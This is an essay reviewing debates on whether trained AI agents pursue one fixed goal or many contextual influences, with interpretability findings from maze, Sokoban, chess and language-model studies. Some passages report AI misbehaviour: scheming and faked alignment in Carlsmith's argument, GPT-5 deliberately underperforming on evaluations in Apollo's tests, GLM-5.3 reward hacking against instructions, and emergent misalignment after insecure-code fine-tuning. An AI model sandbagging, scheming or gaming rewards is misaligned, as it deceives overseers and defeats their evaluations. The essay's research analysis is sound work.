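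Foster's comparison with animals suggests how to tell these agents apart. Eating, mating, fleeing and caring for offspring all tend to spread an animal's genes. Learning that it could clone itself would change an animal's plans if it wanted to spread its genes as such, but not if it had only the separate wants, because cloning would satisfy none of them. A similar experiment on the games agent would have to offer it a way to win that looks nothing like any of the ways it has won before.

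By the end, the two agreed about more than they had expected. Foster listed how the claim had changed.

| | Opening claim | Later claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the argument is about | An agent built around one fixed goal | How the agent behaves in situations like those in training |
| What the agent pursues | *R* | Something close to *G*, a natural reading of what the designers intended |
| What more training does | Brings the agent closer to *R* | Brings it closer to *G*, or its abilities stop growing |
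| Where this applies | Any process of local updates that improves performance | Training in which rewards for whole episodes are the only source of updates |

Foster didn't disagree much with the later claim, but didn't expect that kind of training to produce highly capable agents. Ruthenis thought the argument was still partly about structure, because only certain structures could produce the necessary behavior. The restriction in the last row matters a lot in practice, because training a language model to predict text changes its weights without any reward. The later claim therefore doesn't cover how such a model gets most of its knowledge.

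Another commenter raised the familiar objection that search takes too much computation. Ruthenis replied that an agent can plan at a high level and leave the details to habit, as people do when they decide to make coffee without thinking about each muscle. Ruthenis also thinks people can act roughly as wrapper-minds for a while, for example when trying to earn their first million dollars. This is a plausible description of people, but it makes the wrapper temporary, so something else has to start and stop it.

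### Agents that tidy up their own values

Vladimir Nesov thought that nostalgebraist's essay had missed the main disagreement, which is whether the first very capable AIs would go on to become wrapper-minds or build them. People who expect this don't need to claim that humans, or those first AIs, are already wrapper-minds. Nesov gave two standard reasons for expecting it, without fully endorsing them: consistent decision-making seems to require a fixed goal, and an agent without one would use the universe's resources very inefficiently.

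An agent whose shards make inconsistent trades does have some reason to reconcile them. Suppose a robot will trade three minutes of battery for a dose of cleaning fluid in the kitchen, where its cleaning shard is active. In the corridor, where its charging shard is active, it will trade a dose for one minute of battery. Each round trip leaves it with the same amount of fluid and two minutes less battery. A robot that noticed this could stop the loss by using the same exchange rate in both rooms, say two minutes per dose.

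But after this repair the robot still wants both clean floors and a charged battery. It trades one against the other at a fixed rate, which might count as a single goal in a mathematical sense. Pope made a similar point in the same comments. He thinks that for people, maximizing one consistent measure of value would mean carrying out a deal negotiated among all their values, which is very different from collapsing into one narrow aim. Another commenter suggested that a whole civilization might act like a wrapper-mind even if nothing inside it looked like one.

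Foster notes that contextual goals can be combined into one policy in many ways, and that different parts of the agent may prefer different ways. The shards might therefore also fail to agree, in which case they may keep the existing arrangement. As with Turner's reward button, an agent has a reason to avoid a change that would weaken its present goals. Reflection should remove conflicts that hurt every shard, like the losing trades, but it is less likely to remove a shard that would oppose its own removal.

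Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same uncertainty. In 2022 Soares criticized Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. If training is only about diamonds, Soares argued, it produces a robot that heads for diamonds but never learns to think. Tasks that require real thinking will also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. When the agent becomes smart enough to reflect, all these goals will affect the outcome, and small differences in how it settles conflicts between them could change that outcome completely. For example, many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time but could drop a bomb that kills as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people,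 or less about those nearby.

Soares's argument doesn't require a single final goal. It does give reason to doubt that shards will protect the values developers intended, since the diamond shard would be only one influence among many. It also weakens Ruthenis's claim that harder and more varied tasks push an agent toward *G*, because the same tasks strengthen whatever helps with thinking in general.

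The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way for goals to merge, which he calls value systematization. An agent comes to see its old goals as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For instance, someone who cares about honesty, kindness and fairness might decide that all three matter because they make people happier. Ngo expects pressure toward simplicity to affect goals as well as beliefs, partly because the two are hard to separate in people, for whom wanting something is often much like having a deep belief that it would be good.

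The compression argument also applies to the goals themselves. Suppose an agent has ten local goals that take 30 bits each, 300 in total. A broad goal of 60 bits that covers all ten would save 240 bits. If the broad goal gets two of them wrong, the agent can keep those two as exceptions for another 60 bits and still save 180, or drop them and save the full 240. Merging is shorter either way, but dropping the exceptions changes what the agent does. Compression can therefore favor a broad goal that none of the original shards supported. Those shards would push against the change, though, and people who find a neat moral theory often keep their exceptions.

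### The hospital planner

Even if an agent had an explicit internal goal, that goal might not control what the agent does. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a response to Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith had examined the argument that training seems likely to produce an AI that fakes good behavior, because far more goals would give a capable AI a reason to fake it than would lead it to behave well honestly.

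Belrose and Pope reply that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet networks do learn to add. Counting might still work for goals if an AI's goal came first and its behavior followed from it, as Carlsmith's image of a goal slot suggests. Belrose and Pope therefore argue against the slot too. Belrose later called this "an argument in the alternative", unnecessary for anyone who already rejects the counting argument.

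The argument that goal slots are inefficient relies on Millidge's trade-off between generality and efficiency, and on the fact that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. Wentworth answered that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and they turned out very modular. This is a good reply, because the poor performance of parts that engineers trained separately shows little about which parts a network will form when it trains as a whole.

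Belrose and Pope think that an AI learns heuristics, each active in some contexts, and that people may then find it useful to describe the result as having a goal. They compare the search for a true inner goal to asking whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. In the frog's natural surroundings, snapping at one means snapping at the other, and they think there need not be any further fact about which one the frog is after. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals do seem to explain human behavior. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can represent both the goal and how the ticket serves it. The four robots that behaved identically until someone edited their reward functions are also a problem for a purely behavioral account, because a developer who wants to redirect a robot needs to know how they differ.

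To show that even an explicit objective can fail to describe a system's behavior, Belrose and Pope imagine a system that plans operations for a hospital. A language model proposes *N* plans, a classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that the system's behavior will depend on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the scores, so it won't amount to minimizing lawsuits. With a very large *N*, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate.

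Suppose, for example, that 90% of the proposals are ordinary plans that the classifier scores at 2%, and 9.9% are plans with extra safety checks that it scores at 1%. The remaining 0.1% are plans for endless cleaning, which it scores at 0.1%.

| Plans proposed (*N*) | Picks an ordinary plan | Picks extra checks | Picks endless cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
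| 100 | Under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically never | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | Practically never | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

With few proposals, the language model's tendencies largely determine what happens. As *N* grows, the outcome depends more on the classifier. So the inner objective matters a good deal, but the score governs the system, and it measures lawsuits only imperfectly. Belrose and Pope are right that an objective's name can mislead people about what it will lead to.

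The planner also largely passes the editing test. If the hospital replaces the classifier with one that estimates how long patients will stay, the same language model and selection rule will produce plans for shorter stays, so the classifier works as a goal slot. However, the system can only select from plans the language model generates. If a new goal requires a plan that the model generates once in a million tries, that plan has about a 0.01% chance of appearing among 100 proposals.

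Belrose and Pope also claim that more search wouldn't lead the system to scheme. A plan to blackmail the administration into canceling all surgery wouldn't get an extremely good score, because it lacks the features that marked safe plans in the past. This follows from their choice of scorer, a classifier that rates a plan by its resemblance to past cases without predicting what would happen next. Suppose the scorer were instead a world model that correctly predicted that the blackmail would work and that no surgery would mean no malpractice lawsuits. If the language model proposed this plan once in a million tries, a system with *N* at ten million would almost certainly find it and might well pick it.

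Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a real inner optimizer would be more refined than a single round of random proposals, but they expect it to work similarly, by selecting whatever an internal classifier scores highly. The example therefore leaves open the important question of whether networks learn to score plans by their familiar features or by their predicted consequences.

### Carlsmith and Byrnes reply

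Carlsmith welcomed the essay but thought the failure of one kind of counting shouldn't settle much. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday. Chinese food is a reasonable guess. Learning that Bob chose golf last week, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, would tell us something about his taste in leisure, but the guess about dinner would still seem reasonable. Similarly, networks' success at addition shows that training favors some functions, but not which goals it favors. Carlsmith would give up the counting if someone showed that training disfavors the goals he worries about.

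Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are the same argument. A program that ends at "the goal is" is shorter than one that continues to "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever happens to be in memory then becomes the goal. If specifying helpfulness takes 50 bits, leaving those bits free gives the network 2⁵⁰ possible settings, or about 10¹⁵, of which only one is helpful.

Such counting works only if the system has a goal slot and performs well in training whatever the slot contains. Byrnes's reply assumes such a system, one that can work out that good behavior will serve its goal for now. He accepts that simple game-playing agents can't do this, but his argument is about very capable AI, which he assumes can. A bundle of shards has no set of 50 bits that can be left free, because changing the goal would change the habits that earn reward. The counting therefore can't be a reason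 to expect a goal slot, though it may be a reason to worry about what one would contain.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that an agent has a goal slot, and his distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness leaves room for agents without one. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems have goals only in the weak sense that "goals" is a useful summary of their behavior. But he thinks that systems that reason about how to achieve explicit goals, as strategic people do, would have goals in a stronger sense, however messy their structure. If he is right, the delay thesis matters less for safety than it first appears, because an agent could become dangerous long before it had anything like a wrapper.

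### A goal that grows with the planner

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* predicts that the agent's goal will settle near what training rewarded. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, instead predicts that agents will tend to converge on valuing intelligence itself. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that competition favors agents with this value. The essay accepts that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, a claim known in AI safety as the "orthogonality thesis". But it denies that we should expect an AI that reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with others to keep a narrow goal from its training, such as making paperclips.

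One of the essay's reasons is that a narrow goal takes effort to maintain. A paperclip maximizer that revises its whole understanding of physics has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. The essay's other main evidence comes from people, whose inherited drives have broadened as their knowledge grew. A primate's urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the radiation left over from the early universe, and the desire for status has somehow produced abstract mathematics. The essay supports this with shard theory's point about evolution.

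A small handicap decides the contest only if nothing else, such as one side's head start, decides it earlier. Suppose a rival's resources grow by 10% a year and a paperclip maximizer's by 9.9%, because it spends a hundredth of its growth on keeping its goal intact. The paperclip maximizer would take about 760 years to fall to half its rival's size. By then both would have grown more than 10³¹-fold, far beyond what the Earth could supply. The essay concedes that an AI with a narrow goal might win early and shut out all competitors, and calls this the real crux. It answers that keeping such a position would itself take a great deal of intelligence. But an agent can use intelligence heavily without wanting it for its own sake.

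Several critics thought the essay attacked a position that few people hold. They said the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, and even its strong form claims only that a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond its own complexity. It doesn't say that all goals are equally likely to come out of training or competition. Others pointed out that keeping a goal stable while an AI's concepts change is hard, and that this is already a standard reason to think alignment is hard.

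One commenter rejected the central analogy between intelligence and fitness, arguing that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings. A world in which simple programs can copy themselves using almost no resources, the commenter added, might favor huge numbers of fast, simple agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That reply limits the claim to contests that intelligence decides.

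Another critic asked whether new concepts change goals. Physics students learn that quantum mechanics contradicts their picture of the world, but they don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex. Someone in the same discussion replied that losing one's belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. The difference may be whether the goal depended on the concept that changed, as a religious vocation depends on God existing but a taste for music doesn't depend on any theory of matter. A context-bound influence tied to familiar sights and situations might therefore survive a change of worldview better than a single goal that the agent defines in terms of its deepest theory. Some shards would then be more durable than the delay thesis implies.

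The essay and Ruthenis also have different implications for editing an AI's goal. If a planner's goal is to make paperclips, a developer could in principle replace the goal and keep the planner. If its goal is to become more intelligent, the goal refers to the planner, and every improvement may change what the agent counts as further improvement. The instruction "become more intelligent" could still be stored in a slot, but replacing it might leave a planner whose heuristics, like Stockfish's methods of evaluating positions, had all developed to serve the old goal.

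## What has been found inside small trained agents

Several groups have looked for goals and plans inside real networks, mostly in agents that play simple games. Nobody built a planner into these agents, so any planner they contain must have come from training.

### A mouse drawn to cheese and to a corner

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised. The team studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes, with reward only for reaching a piece of cheese. The walls differed from maze to maze, but the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner therefore earned similar rewards, as did following either cue in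 the earlier two-weight policy.

After training, Mini and colleagues put the cheese in other places. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, so the mouse had to choose. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others, it ignored the cheese and carried on toward the corner.

Three distances predicted what the mouse would do in 82.4% of cases. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. A planner seeking the quickest route to the cheese would not need the straight-line distance, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pull toward it, as shard theory would predict.

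But the evidence that straight-line distance matters is thin. A prediction that leaves it out is still right 81.7% of the time. The researchers also examined 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. In all 13, cheese attracted the mouse more when it was near the corner or few steps away. Straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one. The evidence that the corner matters is much stronger. Even the network trained with cheese spread over a 15-by-15 region was more likely to go for cheese near the corner.

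### What an edit to the cheese changes

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels, that roughly match the maze's layout. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behavior mainly by indicating where the cheese is, but they also carry some other information.

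The researchers then edited the channels by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. The further a square was from the usual route to the top right corner, the harder it was to send the mouse there.

They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of a correct step along the direct route to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse that takes each step correctly with probability 0.695 completes a ten-step route without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, though it may arrive more often than that because it can wander off and come back. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

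This partial success gives some support to the idea of a reusable planner, since the same machinery can guide the mouse to many places. But the experiment didn't show how the network finds its way, and its trouble with unusual destinations suggests that part of its skill is specific to the route it had practiced. Even a full search procedure in this network would not contradict Vendrov, who made an exception for randomized mazes.

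The edits are weaker evidence about whether the network stores its goal separately from its planning ability. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a goal. A mouse that mistakes an empty square for cheese will walk there without having changed its goal, like the robot that mistakes the library for the kitchen. Another edit supports this reading. The researchers took the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it as the mouse moved. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the difference didn't make it pursue cheese more strongly. A real test of whether the goal is separate would be to try to make the mouse seek something other than cheese with equal skill.

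The experiment counts most clearly against a single simple goal, because two destinations influence the same mouse. They could still form one compound goal, such as "get to the corner, but take any cheese that isn't too far out of the way". Training also did not favor either destination. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training may favor the cheese only slightly even when it is sometimes away from the corner. Suppose that the best possible score in each maze is 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse.

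The proof shows that such a mouse is possible, but not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an opponent that looks for the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best score. In their experiments, this kind of training produced cheese-seeking more reliably than a fixed mixture of mazes, though not always. Their result qualifies Ruthenis's claim that varied training eliminates narrower goals, since even a hundred thousand different mazes don't help if the cheese is always in the same corner.

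### Old attractions under new training

The delay thesis predicts that further training will gradually remove the early influences. Brown and Young (2026) tested something close to this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them again with a different object. Afterward they put each agent in mazes with two objects, including many it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects.

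The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in training had required them to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. Brown and Young fitted a score to every object for each agent, assuming that the agent would tend to prefer the object with the higher score. For agents trained without a second, unrewarded object in the maze, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

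The agent's attraction to the first object's color and shape persisted through the second round of training. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to that feature and learned much less about the new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model that closely resembles the update rule in Turner's essay. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values together until the object is valuable enough that the agent reliably pursues it.

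For example, suppose this happens at a value of 4, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross brings "red" and "cross" to 2 each. When training on a red diamond begins, "red" already supplies 2 of the 4, so "red" and "diamond" each need to gain only 1.

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
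| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

This agent has just finished training on red diamonds, but it would still choose a red cross over a red diamond about 73% of the time. If the second object had been a black diamond, "diamond" would have reached 2. The real agents differ from the example because some features are easier to learn than others, and shape generally mattered more than color. Training order explained only a small part of the differences between agents, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well.

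Brown and Young studied behavior, so we can't tell from their scores whether an agent stores a ranking. Separate attractions added together can produce an orderly ranking without one being stored. These agents also choose consistently while keeping old attractions that their latest training never rewarded, so consistent choices are weaker evidence of a unified goal.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

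In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled room. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game from reward alone, without a separate world model. Its network has three layers, which run three times before every move, and a memory that lasts from one move to the next.

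The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from which side. Both did far better when given the network's activity than when given the board, so the network itself had computed much of this information. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

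Bush and colleagues could then watch the agent plan. It extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, its plans became more accurate.

To check that the plans affected behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. For comparison, they also made similar-sized changes in random directions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route.

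| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits also changed the rest of the plan to fit the new route, which is good evidence that the agent plans. But they changed only how the agent reached its goal, and the box still ended up on a target.

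### How the planner works

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the planning in a similar agent to individual weights. An earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the agent often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

The network stores its plan very directly. It has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 channels that hold parts of paths. When they erased the values these channels carried over from the previous move, the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%.

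A plan develops in four steps:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets switch on a few squares next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favor going straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so that a different path can grow.
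4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Separate channels hold pushes that are more than about ten moves away, so the agent can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

The network applies the same extension weights at every square and in every round, so it avoids most of the extra length that a planner had in the earlier maze calculation when it needed a new copy of its program for each round. It also doesn't list and compare complete plans, so it resembles the planner that Wentworth described more than the one that Vendrov argued against. The planning machinery appeared early. The mutual suppression between directions was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps (less than 1%), so habits didn't delay the planner for long, at least in this game.

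The planner is reusable within limits. It can lead boxes to targets anywhere on the board, and it works on boards larger than those in training. On one family of zigzag levels, it failed beyond a width of 15 squares because the values weakened along the path. When the researchers strengthened the extension weights by 20%, it solved these levels up to a width of 25. The planner must therefore depend on a general rule for extending paths, not on remembered solutions.

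It is harder to say whether someone could change the agent's goal separately. The locations of the targets come from the board, so moving a target redirects the agent without any edit, but the aim of getting boxes onto targets is in the weights. The compression argument predicts this division, with the constant part stored and the rest taken from the input. However, the aim is spread across several parts of the network. Target-detecting weights start paths in the channels for several directions, and other signals stop the paths when they arrive. To make the agent push boxes onto some other kind of square, a developer would probably have to change all of these consistently.

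The agent loses 0.1 points for each move in training and usually takes short routes, but this apparent preference isn't stored as a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent length. The agent normally takes a short route because it connects the box to the target sooner. To test this, they started the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

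This agent's preference for short routes is a side effect of how its planner works, so there is no number a developer could change to make it prefer scenic routes. This is an example of the entanglement between goals and planning that shard theory's objection depends on, but it concerns a minor preference. The agent's main goal looks much easier to separate from its planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. They argue that the values in the path channels work partly like scores, since they spread positive and negative information along a path and determine which path the agent chooses. The agent forms and revises plans, but the 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The agent meets that requirement only loosely, because it usually picks whichever path connects first.

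### When look-ahead loses to habit

In 2019, a commenter suggested that AlphaZero's network might already search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a simple probe could identify the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing that activity on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

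Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors, or general impressions of what a good move looks like, can override this look-ahead. This bears on Ruthenis's expectation that a general mechanism would gain priority over the habits around it, because in some positions Leela's habits still determine the move.

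### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

Some networks don't use a general method even when a short one exists. The standard example comes from language models rather than game-playing agents. Addition has a short procedure that children learn in school, and language models' training data contains many sums, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to certain patterns in the problem and raise the scores of certain answers.

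Very rough rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. For 47 + 36, one rule might favor every answer from 80 to 89, and another might favor every answer that ends in 3. Only 83 gets support from both. Lang described shards in nearly the same way, as many narrow influences that add to the scores of the options they favor.

The finding counts against the expectation that training on varied examples produces the shortest program. It fits Vendrov's argument better, because a network can apply many rules at once but has to carry digits one after another. It is weaker evidence about goals, because adding two numbers doesn't require the network to choose among actions that lead to different outcomes. A network could add by rough rules and still plan its actions in a general way.

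### A memorized answer that gives way

Grokking is the best-understood case of a compact solution replacing a bundle of separate ones. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. A small network soon memorizes the sums it was trained on. Much later, without any new examples, it begins to get other sums right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a general method had been growing inside such a network after it memorized its training sums.

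*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to the general method's greater efficiency. Memorization and the general method both fit the training sums, but the general method gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. It forms more slowly, so memorization comes first. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, then gradually shifts the network to the general method.

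A 12-hour clock has 144 possible sums. Suppose that each memorized sum adds 1 unit to the weight penalty, and that the general method adds 60 units however many sums it covers. With 100 training sums, memorizing adds 100 units, 40 more than the general method. With 40 training sums, it adds 40 units, 20 fewer than the general method. So a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorizing if its training continues on only 40 sums.

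The experiments in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* confirmed this surprising prediction. Networks lost the general method when the training set fell below a critical size. The strength of the weight decay did not affect their final performance, as expected if stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both solutions in the same proportion.

Grokking resembles the change that the delay thesis predicts, because narrow solutions come first and score perfectly in training, yet a general one later replaces them. But the switch happens because memorization takes up more of the network's capacity with every new example, and a context-bound influence need not. "Go to the corner" takes no more capacity after 100,000 mazes than after ten. The comparison works better for an agent that acquires a new influence with every new kind of task. Its influences would add up, and a broad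 goal that covered them all could eventually require fewer weights, as in Ngo's account of how values merge.

Modular addition also has only one right answer to each sum. In the maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are both general and compact, so a preference for small weights doesn't determine which one the network keeps. According to the earlier calculation, that preference may favor keeping both cues if they always appear together.

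### A goal that changes late in training

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed a late switch that does involve a goal. Their agents controlled a mouse in an open room of 11 by 11 squares. In the runs they examined most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agents typically went through three long stages, with quick changes between them. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese only if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

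The researchers estimated the learning coefficient at each stage. This measure from singular learning theory is higher when a solution takes up less room. It averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, so the policy became more complex at each switch. This seems to be the reverse of grokking, in which a network that already gets every training example right switches to a solution with smaller weights. The mouse was losing reward, and it switched to a solution that takes up less room because that solution earned more.

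Elliott and colleagues derive when an idealized learner should make such a switch. If the better policy raises the average score by ΔG and the learning coefficient by Δλ, the switch comes after about *n* episodes, where

n / log n = Δλ / ΔG

Going from the second stage to the third raises the coefficient by about 203. If cheese-seeking adds 0.1 to the average score, the learner should switch after about 20,000 episodes. If it adds only 0.01, because the cheese is seldom away from the corner, the switch should take about 250,000. How closely gradient descent follows this ideal is still an open question, but the formula gives the delay thesis an estimate of how long the delay should be, which it previously lacked. The formula also implies that an influence may never disappear if it barely lowers the agent's average score.

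When Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for arriving late, some agents skipped the second stage and went directly from random moves to seeking cheese. Compression seems to play a part at the end, since the estimated complexity slowly fell during the third stage while the behavior stayed almost the same. But the final policy doesn't need a planner, because in a room without inner walls the mouse can compare its own row and column with those of the cheese.

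The mouse lost its attraction to the corner in this room because heading there reduced its reward whenever the cheese lay off its route. Brown and Young trained an agent first on red crosses and then on black diamonds with no other object in the maze. The agent stayed attracted to red crosses because, with none present in the second stage, the attraction never reduced its reward.

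## What language models show when the goal arrives in the prompt

In 2022, Ivan Vendrov expected a general planner with simple objectives to emerge only after training on a massive number of tasks. Developers now train language models that broadly. They first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then train it further, with much of that training being reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes reinforcement learning on "diverse, long-horizon interactions". As of late 2026, the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

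These models behave as if they have a reusable planner. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a later model in the GLM series, on 13 simulated cyberattacks. The model had to choose a way into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed. It completed three at least once. Habits tied to particular networks could hardly explain this, though the tests don't show how the model found its plans. It is much less clear whether such a model stores its goals apart from its planning ability, and whether it has one goal or many.

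### A destination field made of words

Users redirect a language model by typing a different request. The same model can plan a holiday for one person and look for a software bug for the next, using the same weights. In the maze calculation, compression pressure favored storing whatever stayed constant during training and taking the rest from the input. Requests vary throughout training, and language models do take them from the input. The models are therefore retargetable by design, and redirecting them doesn't require finding a goal slot among the weights.

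The prompt can set long-term goals as well as small tasks. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the evaluation company Apollo Research tested how often the model deceives people. The system prompt is the text a developer places before the user's messages, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals placed there significantly influenced the deception. Some of these prompts told the model that it had only one goal. In some tests, GPT-5 deliberately did badly on an evaluation so that nobody would remove capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Keeping those capabilities was a subgoal of the long-term goal, which is how Wentworth expected a general planner to work.

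A goal in the prompt is different from a goal in the weights. Suppose a robot goes to whichever room someone has written on a card. A new card sends it to a new room, but its stored goal of following the card stays the same. A language model must also store something that makes it act on requests, refuse some of them, and fill in what the user left out. These dispositions could amount to one goal, such as doing what a good assistant would do, or they could be thousands of separate influences. The ease of changing a model's task through the prompt is consistent with both possibilities.

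Standing dispositions can also override the prompt. In another of Irregular's tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training. According to Help Net Security, it repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The researchers called this reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the developers didn't intend. As with GPT-OSS-20B and its useless key, the behavior alone isn't enough to identify the cause, which could be a stored pull toward correct answers, a habit of reciting familiar code, or a failure to notice that the code came from memory.

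A model's situation may also affect which considerations carry weight. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from letting that knowledge constrain the choice. A model might be able to explain the harm an action would do, yet give it little weight after many steps of trying to get past an obstacle. Shard theory would predict this, since the pull toward finishing would be most active in the middle of a task. A planner that scored every plan by its predicted consequences wouldn't have this problem.

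### Narrow lessons with broad results

If a model's dispositions are bound to contexts, training in one narrow area should mostly change its behavior in that area. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found what looked like the opposite. They fine-tuned language models, which means training them further on a small, specialized dataset, to write code with security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Experts had not expected it, according to a survey mentioned in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. (This Turner is not the Turner of shard theory.)

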